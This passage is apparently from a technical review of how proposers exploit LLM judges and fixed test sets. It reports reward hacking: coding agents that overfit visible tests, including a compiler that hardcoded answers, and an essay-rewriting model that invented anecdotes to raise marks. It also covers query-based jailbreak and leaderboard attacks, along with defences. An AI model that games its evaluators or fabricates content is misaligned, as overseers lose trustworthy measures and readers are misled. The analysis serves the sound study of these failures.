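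Selection is still risky because the same limit doesn't protect against errors that the proposer already makes often. On the hard task above, a 2% false-positive rate was enough for selection to go badly wrong. The limit also stops applying once the judge's answers reach the proposer by another route. Wachi and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover self-refinement or other adaptive search. They expect these could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they haven't measured this.

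Training is one such route, because developers often sample many solutions, keep those the judge passes, and train the proposer on them. *Mining or Synthesis?* calls a large sampling budget a "probability amplifier" because a solution that almost never passes can still enter the training data if the model makes enough attempts. A false positive that first occurred once in a thousand attempts then becomes an example for the model to imitate.

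## Rewriting in response to the judge

When software only selects among independent drafts, every draft has the same chance $p$ of being correct and passing, and the same chance $q$ of being wrong and passing. If the proposer sees the judge's feedback, both chances can change from one attempt to the next, and the judge's answers don't show which one is changing.

Suppose a proposer starts with $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.01$, stops at the first attempt that passes, and gives up after 20 attempts. It might use the feedback to fix real faults, raising $p$ by one percentage point each round, or to learn the judge's preferences, raising $q$ by the same amount.

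| | Tasks with a pass | Correct | Wrong | Share of passes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 71% | 59% | 12% | 83% |
| Feedback raises $p$ | 97% | 88% | 9% | 91% |
| Feedback raises $q$ | 97% | 43% | 54% | 44% |

The two feedback loops are equally likely to pass in every round, so nobody could use the record of verdicts to tell them apart. The loop that learns what the judge tends to accept also ends with fewer correct outputs than the independent attempts, because false positives stop it before it reaches a correct output.

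*More Convincing, Not More Correct* measured a rise in $q$, although during training rather than rewriting. A small model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its own verdicts. The required format left it little room to reason, which held its accuracy near 20% throughout. The judge passed 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. In the notation above, $q$ rose from about 0.52 to 0.72 while $p$ stayed near 0.20, so the share of passes that were correct fell from 28% to 21%.

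In a control run, the same training rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, and the judge's pass rate did not inflate, which is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the rise. The effect depended on how often the model was wrong to begin with. When the model could reason normally and got 84% of its answers right, training left a gap of 9 percentage points between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy, compared with 74 points in the restricted format.

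### Essays rewritten for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for the same divergence in a loop that doesn't change the model's weights. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated, but they paid people to rate the results.

The experiment began with 23 college application essays written by people. In each round, a judge commented on the essay and marked it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, and also gave an overall mark. An author then rewrote the essay using the comments and marks. The same model played both roles, under different instructions. Each run lasted five rounds and produced six versions of the essay, including the original. The new version always replaced the old one, even if its mark was lower, so the judge could affect the essay only through its comments and marks.

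Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds of the conversation, which gives four settings and 92 runs per model. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated every essay against the judge's rubric, and none of them saw two versions from the same run. A second copy of the judge, which the paper calls the offline judge, also marked each essay without seeing or influencing the conversation.

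With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then climbed well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. For the other qualities, the human marks levelled off after one rewrite or declined towards the end. GPT-4 did better. Its judge still gave marks that were too high, especially in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose in the later ones.

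Two sample runs in the paper's appendix show how the marks changed. In the GPT-3.5 run, the author once returned the essay apparently unchanged, and the judge cut the essay's mark for detail from 9 to 7. In the GPT-4 run, the original essay was a list of advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. The author added a lonely semester "during my college years", although the essay was meant to be by someone applying to college, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author added a lawyer friend called Lisa.

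An applicant who sent in that essay would be lying. The rubric didn't include truthfulness, and a rater who saw only one essay from each run had no sure way of knowing that the stories were new. The human ratings are a good check on how well the essays read, but they could easily miss this kind of fabrication.

### Shared history and the attack reading

Pan and colleagues suggest that the loop pushes the essay towards an adversarial example that fools both author and judge, since they are the same model, but the results from their offline judge make this doubtful. The offline judge is also the same model, so such an essay should fool it too, but with GPT-3.5 its marks stayed close to the human ones.

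Splitting the judge's error into two parts shows what this means. If $J(x,H)$ is the mark for essay $x$ from a judge that can see history $H$, and $J(x,\varnothing)$ is the mark from a judge with no history, then

$$J(x,H) - Q(x) = \big[J(x,H) - J(x,\varnothing)\big] + \big[J(x,\varnothing) - Q(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the conversation adds to the mark of an unchanged text, and the second is the error a fresh judge makes on that text. An attack on an image classifier enlarges only the second, because the classifier will mislabel the altered image each time it is given it. In the GPT-3.5 essays, most of the gap was in the first bracket, so most of the inflation would have disappeared if the same model had marked the finished essay in a new conversation.

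Much of this failure therefore came from the shared conversation, and it isn't evidence that the author had found a flaw in the judge by searching. The search was also weak, because it used only five rewrites and had no rule for discarding bad ones.

History alone doesn't explain the inflation either. The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones was clear when the author and the judge both saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. When they saw different amounts of history, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though the judge saw three rounds in one of those settings. The two roles may come to misread the rubric in the same ways when they work from the same record, as Pan and colleagues had suspected. But each setting had only 23 starting essays, so the significance tests may have missed a real gap. Mismatched histories are worth testing further, but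 relying on them as a defence would be rash.

As an easy precaution, the company with the supplier report can have the judge score each draft without seeing the earlier drafts or its own earlier comments. This removes the first bracket but not the second. A loop that runs longer and keeps only its best-scoring drafts would put far more pressure on the second than five rounds of essay editing did.

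Taking the judge out of the loop isn't obviously safer. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared a model that kept rewriting its answers with a version in which a judge checked each rewrite and stopped the process when quality dropped. Quality improved inconsistently from round to round without the judge. The version with the judge reached a win rate of up to 72.5%, though the judge made little difference in the first one or two rounds. A win means the evaluator preferred one text to another, so the figure is convincing only to the extent that the evaluator didn't share the judge's preferences. Still, a model that rewrites without feedback can also make its work worse.

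### A prompt optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

A prompt optimiser optimises against the judge more strongly than the essay loop did, because it keeps whichever version scores best. Wahi's field report covers months of running such loops on contract review, compliance review and code assessment. In the case described earlier, the optimiser raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by filling them with terms the judge favoured, while precision at finding defects did not change. The optimiser found those terms without any hint from the record of earlier edits.

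All of that rise seems to be judge error, but the errors may not all be false positives. Wahi describes an explanation that a judge of this kind failed only because a standard phrase was missing, although the model and the human reviewer had flagged the same clause and agreed that it was invalid. If many of the original failures were like that, the stock vocabulary helped some sound explanations pass along with the bad ones. The true rate of sound reasoning could then have been well above 23.1% all along and still be below 80.0%, so the scores are weak evidence of how good the reasoning was.

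A single set of explanations would need at least 65 members to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, but none of the compliance suites has more than 19 cases. Either the figures pool several suites, or the two rates come from different sets of explanations. Wahi reports neither the number of cases nor the precision figures, so the exact size of the jump shouldn't carry much weight. Wahi's later framework paper repeats the two percentages without a new experiment, so it doesn't confirm them.

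### Six attempts to repair the judge

If an optimiser exploits the judge's preferences, an obvious response is to fix the judge. Wahi tried this with the judge that rated code quality, using 54 software directories that already had reference scores. The table converts the reported percentages into counts.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
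| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes in the field report that telling a judge what to value achieves little, while constraining the order in which it writes helps. The counts support this only weakly, for reasons Wahi discloses. Rounds 2 to 5 stayed within two directories of the starting point, and the winning change beat the original instructions by three. Each figure comes from a single run. People had scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the rest, so most of the table measures agreement with another model.

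*More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives stronger support for a similar idea. When the judge was told to recompute the answer before judging, it still passed 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it passed 1%. In both studies the gain came from making the judge do its own work before it reached a verdict. The large improvement was on mathematics, however, where the judge can compare the candidate's number with its own, whereas a judge of supplier reports can't first write the correct report to compare against.

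### Guardrails and their thirteen interventions

Wahi's other response was to give the judge less authority. In the final system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a small edit to the instructions, and a third reviews the text of that edit. None of them can apply the edit. A coordinating agent first runs mechanical checks, which limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to use tools, and confirm that the new instructions still work with the surrounding software. An edit that fails these checks can't go through, even if the reviewing model approves it. The agent applies an accepted edit, reruns the test cases, and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls and repairs don't help.

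Over about fifty rounds on ten suites, the field report counts 13 rejections and reversals:

- Six edits passed the checks and the review, then lowered the pass rate. One suite fell from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three edits told the model to read files or run commands.
- Two edits added too many examples.
- One edit replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder.
- One run passed a case that no honest answer could pass.

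The individual cases are less impressive than their total. Both rejections for extra examples happened because the drafting model's instructions allowed more examples than the mechanical check did. The placeholder case is the early prototype incident in which the loop adopted the broken instructions. Wahi says elsewhere in the paper that only a human audit caught it, so it is hard to see how it can also count as a success for an automatic gate.

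The six reversals are the most substantial item, and they show that a model can't reliably predict an edit's effects just by reading it. The gate reverses an edit when the pass rate falls, but in most of these suites an LLM judge helps determine the pass rate, so an edit that games the judge raises it and isn't reversed. The stock vocabulary, which added 57 points, would have easily passed this gate unless the reviewing model had objected to it.

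Held-out test cases don't solve this problem if the same judge marks them. In the largest run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser used and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held-out cases. That suggests the new instructions weren't just fitted to the first 81. But an LLM judge marked both groups, so a trick that earned undeserved passes in one would probably have done so in the other.

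Besides its single author and small suites, the field report is limited because all the models come from one proprietary family and nobody outside can rerun the work. Wahi also warns readers not to use the list of failures to infer how often each kind happens.

### Coding agents and the tests they can see

Test results don't depend on word choice, but they can still mislead a model. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) describes a model that writes a program and then sees one failed test, while all the other tests stay hidden. The failed test had been deliberately altered. The model revised its program to fit that test, and the new version passed it but passed only one of the hidden tests.

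*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often gains on a public score fail to carry over to a hidden one. Agents built on three models from late 2025 edited code for 100 steps, checking the public score as they went. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, they tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with the kernel inside it. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the public score used some of the test instances and the hidden score used all of them.

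The public score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. The paper calls all of these reward hacking, which is a broad use of the term. It includes a kernel that is faster but accounts for too little of the training time to matter, and one that fails in a full model. For KernelBench the threshold is zero change, so a public gain of 1% with a hidden loss of 0.1% counts too. These are false positives if true quality means faster training, but the percentages don't show how often an agent exploited a flaw in the test.

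On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. This fits the claim that score diverges from quality as queries accumulate, but it doesn't show that later gains were more likely to be false. As with best-of-n, a longer search gives more tasks a public gain, so the difference would widen even if every gain had the same odds of being real.

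The headline rates also pool five versions of the agent, four of which sometimes reviewed their own history for signs of cheating. The version without reviews had rates of 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench. Reviewing after each new best score lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate to 64.8%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps helped on KernelBench, but reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't, so the improvement at 15% looks more like noise than a real effect.

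The researchers have since rebuilt the study around 30 larger programming tasks and moved these figures to an appendix. In the current version, the visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. The strongest agents pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

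In the most striking case, the task was to write a C compiler. One program in the search was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another only recognised the visible test programs and returned answers the agent had worked out in advance, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because its visible score was higher. The agent had more than black-box access because it knew the test programs, but the search needed only the scores to discard the real compiler.

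Deliberate cheating of this sort was rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked alone but failed together. Adding combined tests to the visible set shrank the difference from 35 points to 9 on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

Another comparison suggests that querying the visible tests doesn't explain all of the difference. The researchers tested a C compiler that another model had written under human supervision, without using this benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a difference of 14.5 points, compared with the agents' median of 55 points on this task. Most of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its own test suite never checked for.

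### How independent the quality checks were

The studies differ in how closely their independent check matched what the judge was scoring.

| Study | Independent check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Three people per essay, using the judge's rubric | Whether the new content was true |
| Wahi | Precision at finding defects | Whether the explanations themselves improved |
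| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | An answer key the judge never saw | Whether the working behind an answer was sound |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Full training runs or the complete set of test instances | Whether a failed gain came from a flaw in the test or from a harder goal |

The mismatch is greatest in the contract case, where the judge scored explanations but the check measured whether the model found the right defects. Nobody independently rated the explanations that gained 57 points. A stock preamble probably didn't improve them, but this is an inference. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found that edits meant to preserve meaning raised judges' scores within 25 queries in over 65% of cases. They used a language model to check that the meaning had survived.

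The essay study has the closest human check but the fewest queries. The coding study has many more queries, but its hidden measure is harder than its public one from the start. The mathematics study shows the cause most clearly, because it has an answer key and a control run, but its model's weights changed. None of the three studies followed an untrained proposer through a long series of rewrites, with a fresh judge for each draft and people rating every version. That experiment would settle how fast the company's redrafting loop goes wrong.

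## How much each answer from the judge reveals

During a redrafting loop, the judge's answers are the proposer's only way to learn what the judge rewards. Information theory measures how much information each answer can carry, and in some cases this gives a minimum number of queries that an attack needs.

The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a proposer thinks it equally likely that the judge rewards footnotes or ignores them. An answer that settles the matter is worth one bit. If $T$ is what the proposer wants to know and $Z$ is the judge's answer, the mutual information is

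$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before the answer and $H(T \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after it. For a yes-or-no matter with probability $p$ of "yes", the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is one bit when $p$ is a half, and it falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain.

### Ceilings for verdicts, scores and critiques

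An answer with $K$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Critique of 50 words from a 1,000-word vocabulary | $1{,}000^{50}$ | 498 |

Most answers reveal much less than this. A judge that passes one draft in 100 gives the proposer only 0.08 bits per verdict on average, because the proposer already expects a fail. Noise also reduces the information in each verdict. If a judge passes half of all drafts but returns the wrong verdict one time in ten at random, each verdict gives 0.53 bits about the noise-free verdict. Landesberg's judge used only about twenty values on its scale of 0 to 100, so each score could reveal at most 4.3 bits instead of 6.7.

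In the 100-coordinate image example, the score after each push was a decimal number but had only two possible values, so it revealed one bit. When the first push was wrong, the attacker already knew what the second query would return, so that query revealed nothing. The attacker therefore learned 67 directions from about 100 queries, or two thirds of a bit per query. An attacker who saw only labels would have learned nothing from the early pushes.

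*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one bit per query can be enough for an attack to succeed even against deployed safety classifiers. However, the attacks took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, and so many flagged requests would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

A critique can reveal far more, but much of it may repeat earlier comments or describe faults the proposer already knew about. A comment such as "The revenue figure has no source" shows the proposer both how to improve the report and that this judge looks for sources. The mutual information between the critique and the judge's preferences includes both kinds of information, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the loop will go wrong.

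### What a limit on bits guarantees

Restricting the number of possible answers limits what an attack can achieve. After $N$ pass-or-fail answers, the proposer has seen one of at most $2^N$ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final submission. The proposer's chance of success is therefore at most $2^N$ times that of the best blind guess.

In the image example, a blind guess at all 100 pushes had a 1.3 in a trillion chance of succeeding. An attacker who receives one bit per query therefore needs at least 40 queries to be sure of success, and the actual attack took about 100. The limit on selection follows from the same rule, because choosing one of $n$ drafts uses at most $\log_2 n$ bits from the judge.

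This argument rarely gives a usable number for a company's judge, because nobody knows the chance that a blind guess would find a serious error. If one draft in fifty already contains such an error, the limit gives no protection once the judge's answers have revealed six bits.

### A claimed law relating bits to queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, claimed a stronger result for attacks on language models. They call the property that the attacker wants to infer $T$. It may be a yes-or-no flag, such as whether an attack works, or a hidden piece of text. If no query reveals more than $I$ bits about $T$, they say, then an attacker who will accept a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure needs at least

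$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. With a leak of a tenth of a bit per query and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 66 queries. Halving the leak would double the number.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the information the guesser lacks. For a yes-or-no target, it gives

$$h(P_{\text{err}}) \geq H(T) - N I$$

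where $P_{\text{err}}$ is the chance of guessing wrong. If that chance must be no more than $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below a half, then

$$N \geq \frac{H(T) - h(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

Kaneko and Baldwin instead replace the left side of Fano's inequality with the larger quantity $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and conclude that $NI \geq \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. But the substitution gives $NI \geq H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which puts no limit on the attacker once $\varepsilon$ is small.

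The correct bound is much weaker. For an evenly balanced target and a 1% chance of failure $\varepsilon$, Fano's inequality requires at least $0.92/I$ queries, whereas the claimed bound requires $6.6/I$. At 0.1%, the figures are $0.99/I$ and $10/I$. The correct figure never exceeds $1/I$, however small $\varepsilon$ gets.

The proof is faulty, and a simple case shows that the claim is also false. Suppose the model's answer states whether $T$ is yes or no. Each query then reveals one bit, and one query is enough to be certain. But the claimed bound would require ten queries for a 0.1% chance of failure.

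The logarithm does appear when answers are noisy. Suppose each answer reveals $T$ half the time and is otherwise blank. The attacker then fails only if every answer is blank and it guesses wrong. The probability of this halves with each query and falls below 0.1% after nine. But each answer carries half a bit, so the claimed minimum for that error rate is 20 queries, even though nine are enough.

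There is another gap in the proof when the attack is adaptive. Kaneko and Baldwin define $I$ as the most that any query could reveal before the attacker has seen any answers, but earlier answers can make a later query more informative. Suppose a password is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and three queries are available:

- One shows whether the password is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D, but half the time it returns nothing.
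- One distinguishes A from B, but returns a coin toss if the password is C or D.
- One distinguishes C from D, but returns a coin toss if the password is A or B.

At the start, each query reveals half a bit. An attacker who learns the pair from the first query can choose a second that reveals a full bit. With this strategy, two queries reveal 1.25 bits on average, more than the one bit the proof allows. The corrected bound holds if $I$ is the most that a query can reveal at any stage of the attack.

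For hidden text, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound based on the number of possible texts, $K$. An attacker needs at least $((1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1)/I$ queries, with the same correction to $I$. To recover a passage of 100 words drawn at random from a 1,000-word vocabulary, an attacker must gather nearly 1,000 bits. This bound grows with the size of the secret and hardly changes with the tolerated chance of failure.

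### The averaged divergences

Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that a well-designed attack can match their bound. For a balanced yes-or-no target, they equate mutual information with the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from the answers under "yes" to the answers under "no", and one in the other direction. This is a different quantity. Mutual information compares each set of answers with the mixture of the two, which gives the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

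$$I(Z;T) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P_1 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(P_0 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

$P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities of the possible answers when $T$ is yes and when it is no. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, but the average that Kaneko and Baldwin use has no upper limit. If an answer matches the truth 99% of the time, the mutual information is 0.92 bits and Kaneko and Baldwin's average is 6.5 bits.

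This mistake doesn't invalidate Kaneko and Baldwin's argument that an attacker can succeed within roughly the stated number of queries. Both divergences are at least twice the mutual information, so their attack does better than they say. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari et al., 2026) proves directly that $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ independent answers, which Kaneko and Baldwin present as a minimum, are always enough for a balanced yes-or-no target.

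Mutual information is still a reasonable guide when each answer reveals very little. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that, for a balanced target, the number of independent answers needed depends on the Hellinger divergence, another measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. That divergence is nearly proportional to the mutual information when the signal is faint.

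Richter and colleagues also show that an attacker can need many more queries if each answer is turned into a verdict before the answers are combined. Suppose 99 answers in 100 are blank and the remaining one gives the truth. An attacker who can see the blanks needs about 390 queries to reduce the chance of error to 1%. If the software replaces every blank with a random yes or no, the attacker has to take a majority vote and needs about 54,000. The true answers arrive just as often, but the attacker can no longer distinguish them from the random ones.

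### What the experiments support

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. The attacker tried to extract a model's hidden instructions, get a harmful answer, or recover text the model had been made to forget. The attacker saw either the reply alone or the reply with the model's token probabilities, its written reasoning, or both. Kaneko and Baldwin used a neural network to estimate how many bits of information each kind of disclosure gave about the attack's success.

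Two adaptive methods, PAIR and GCG, revised their requests based on feedback. A non-adaptive method only paraphrased a starting request. Each search used at most 2,000 queries.

Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the judge's reply, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the estimated leak. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The average slopes for adaptive attacks were between −0.97 and −1.03 on all seven models. For non-adaptive attacks they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as one would expect from a method that doesn't use most of the leaked information.

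These results are good evidence that fuller disclosure speeds up an adaptive attack, since the experiment varied the disclosure directly. The slope is weaker evidence for the theory, because the theorem concerns guesses about a fixed $T$, while the experiments count attempts until one succeeds. An attacker can know for certain that every attempt has failed and still not have found a jailbreak.

Part of the inverse relation may also be arithmetic. If a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the average wait is $1/p$ queries. The estimated leak can't exceed $h(p)$, the uncertainty about whether an attempt succeeded, which rises with $p$. When the success rate goes from one in 1,000 to one in 30, the wait falls by a factor of about 33 and the limit rises by a factor of about 18. The slope would then be about −1.2 even if the attacker learned nothing from the feedback.

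The significance tests raise a further doubt. Kaneko and Baldwin say that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One p-value that low is unremarkable among so many tests. The value of 0.978 for one OLMo model is odder, because the table describes it as the smallest p-value from three tasks. If the tests were independent and the slopes were −1, the smallest of three p-values would be that high about once in 90,000 times. There is probably an error in either the tests or their description.

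GCG normally also uses the target model's gradients, which the estimated leak does not count. The extra signals also came from the target model, whereas in a redrafting loop they would come from the judge. A company can reasonably expect a critique to speed up the search more than a verdict would, but it can't use the formula to set a safe limit on queries.

### Recovering hidden labels from a leaderboard

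Machine-learning competitions are a simpler case because the secret has a known length. A host such as Kaggle publishes test questions but hides the answers, or labels. Contestants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how many are correct. They can then revise and resubmit.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant can climb the leaderboard without studying the questions. Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no labels. The contestant submits $k$ random sets of answers, keeps those that match at least half of the labels, and takes their majority vote on each question. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) also uses the low-scoring sets by reversing every answer in them, so a set that is 48% correct becomes 52% correct.

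A random set of answers typically misses 50% by a small amount. After the reversals, each set is right on any given question with a probability of about $0.5 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$. This advantage is tiny, but it adds up over $k$ votes, and the final accuracy on the hidden labels is about

$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The table gives approximate results for 1,000 submissions on 1,000 labels.

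| Strategy | Accuracy on the hidden labels | Accuracy on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Submit one random set | 50% | 50% |
| Keep the best of 1,000 random sets | 55% | 50% |
| Majority of the sets that score at least half | 71% | 50% |
| Reverse the low scorers, then take the majority | 79% | 50% |

Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels also reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

The gap between 55% and 79% comes from using the feedback only once. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) points out that the queries in this kind of attack don't depend on one another, and that only the final submission uses the scores. Selection uses the same 1,000 scores to pick one set and discards the information in the other scores.

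The attack in the last row needs only one bit from each score, which is whether the score is above or below half. A full score for a random submission carries about 6 bits, so recovering all 1,000 labels from full scores would take at least 166 random submissions. Feldman and colleagues cite results that reduce the number of queries for full recovery to the order of $n/\log n$, though this takes a much cleverer method than a majority vote.

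This works even if every label on the leaderboard is correct. The leaderboard counts the matches correctly, but true quality is accuracy on new questions, and the contestant has fitted the answers to one sample. A fixed set of test cases can therefore have false positives even if a perfect judge marks every case. The same applies to a prompt optimiser that repeatedly sees its pass rate on the same 81 contracts. The optimiser has less freedom than the contestant, however, because it writes one set of instructions for all the contracts and can't easily change its answer to one without affecting the others.

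In practice, honest contestants seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with results on a separate final test in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Feldman and colleagues found that the attack is also harder when there are more possible labels. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test pictures and 1,000 labels, inflated accuracy by only about 3% with 5,000 queries. They think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to make such an attack by accident. The competition results are only partly reassuring for automated loops, which can make far more queries than most contestants.

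### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed the *Ladder*, a leaderboard that limits how much it reveals over a whole competition. It stores the best score it has reported so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

With a step of 10 percentage points, a contestant can see only about ten improvements, however many submissions they make. Most answers repeat the previous one and carry very little information. Blum and Hardt show that the full record of $k$ answers can be written down in at most

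$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 10 points, this is about 184 bits, whereas 1,000 ordinary scores from random submissions could carry about 6,000.

The guarantee follows from counting the possible histories, as in the earlier limit on blind guesses. Any fixed submission is very unlikely to score far from its true accuracy on a large test. If there are few possible histories, there are also few submissions that the contestant could ever make, and probably none of them is far off. With a suitable step, the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far is at most about

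$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to a constant factor. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the gap can grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and a step of 10 points, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 36 points of the true score. Ignoring the logarithm, making the guarantee ten times as precise requires 1,000 times as many labels.

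The Ladder does much better than this against the majority attack. Among 1,000 random submissions, only about seven set a new record, so the contestant has very few useful sets to combine. Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, which suggests that honest contestants would have lost little. That competition had shown little overfitting, so its data could not be used to test whether the Ladder prevents overfitting.

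### Attacks that use more accounts or submissions

The Ladder's guarantee covers one record of best scores. If each account has its own record, a contestant with many accounts can gather information from all of them. Zheng proves a version of the guarantee in which the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. If the contestant uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard that rounds scores to the same precision. Blum and Hardt had anticipated the problem and suggested keeping a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team. In a loop with a judge, a new session with no memory of the previous best score has the same effect as a new account.

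Zheng also defeated a version of the Ladder that has no fixed step. This version reports a new score if the improvement looks statistically significant given the variation between the two submissions. Nearly identical submissions vary little, so a small improvement passes. If a contestant changes two answers out of $n$ and both become right, accuracy rises by $2/n$, while the test requires only about $1.4/n$. A contestant can therefore raise the score steadily through repeated small changes, much as random search does on images.

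*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows how to get more feedback from the original Ladder. A contestant who already knows some of the labels can answer those questions wrongly at first and correct them gradually. The contestant's score can then keep improving, so the Ladder keeps reporting new scores for the random answers to the other questions. Hardt uses this idea to prove that no leaderboard whose new scores stay close to the actual ones can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about $n^{-1/3}$. A version of the Ladder with random noise achieves about $n^{-0.4}$.

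Small test sets are the most vulnerable to repeated queries. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a competition with 120 data points, about a third of them used for the leaderboard, and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome. The contestant submitted a model for each measurement and kept the last one reported as an improvement. In the next round, the contestant tried adding each of the remaining measurements to that model. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the Ladder was about 0.4, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. Its expected error on fresh data was close to 1.

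## Limiting or withholding access to the judge

The Ladder limits an attack by reporting fewer scores. A developer can also distort the scores, cap the number of queries, repair the judge, add a second judge, or remove the judge once the system is in use. Each of these measures weakens one of the attack's four premises: the judge has errors that the proposer can reach, the proposer sees feedback and may resubmit, the loop uses that feedback to raise the score, and some errors are easier to find than real improvements. Most of these measures also hinder a proposer that is honestly improving its work.

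### Random noise

Adding noise targets the third premise, since the proposer still receives feedback but has more trouble using it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds a small random change to every picture before the classifier scores it. Someone who submits one photograph to get a label will rarely notice. An attacker running random search has to compare the scores of two nearly identical pictures, and the noise can easily exceed the difference between them. The attacker then keeps some changes that hurt the attack and discards some that would have helped it.

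The protection depends on how large the defender's noise is compared with the attacker's steps. An attacker can take bigger steps, but these make the search less accurate. When Qin and colleagues made the steps five times larger, the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet rose from about 5% to 23% and 26%. The noise also reduces the defender's accuracy somewhat. One classifier's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

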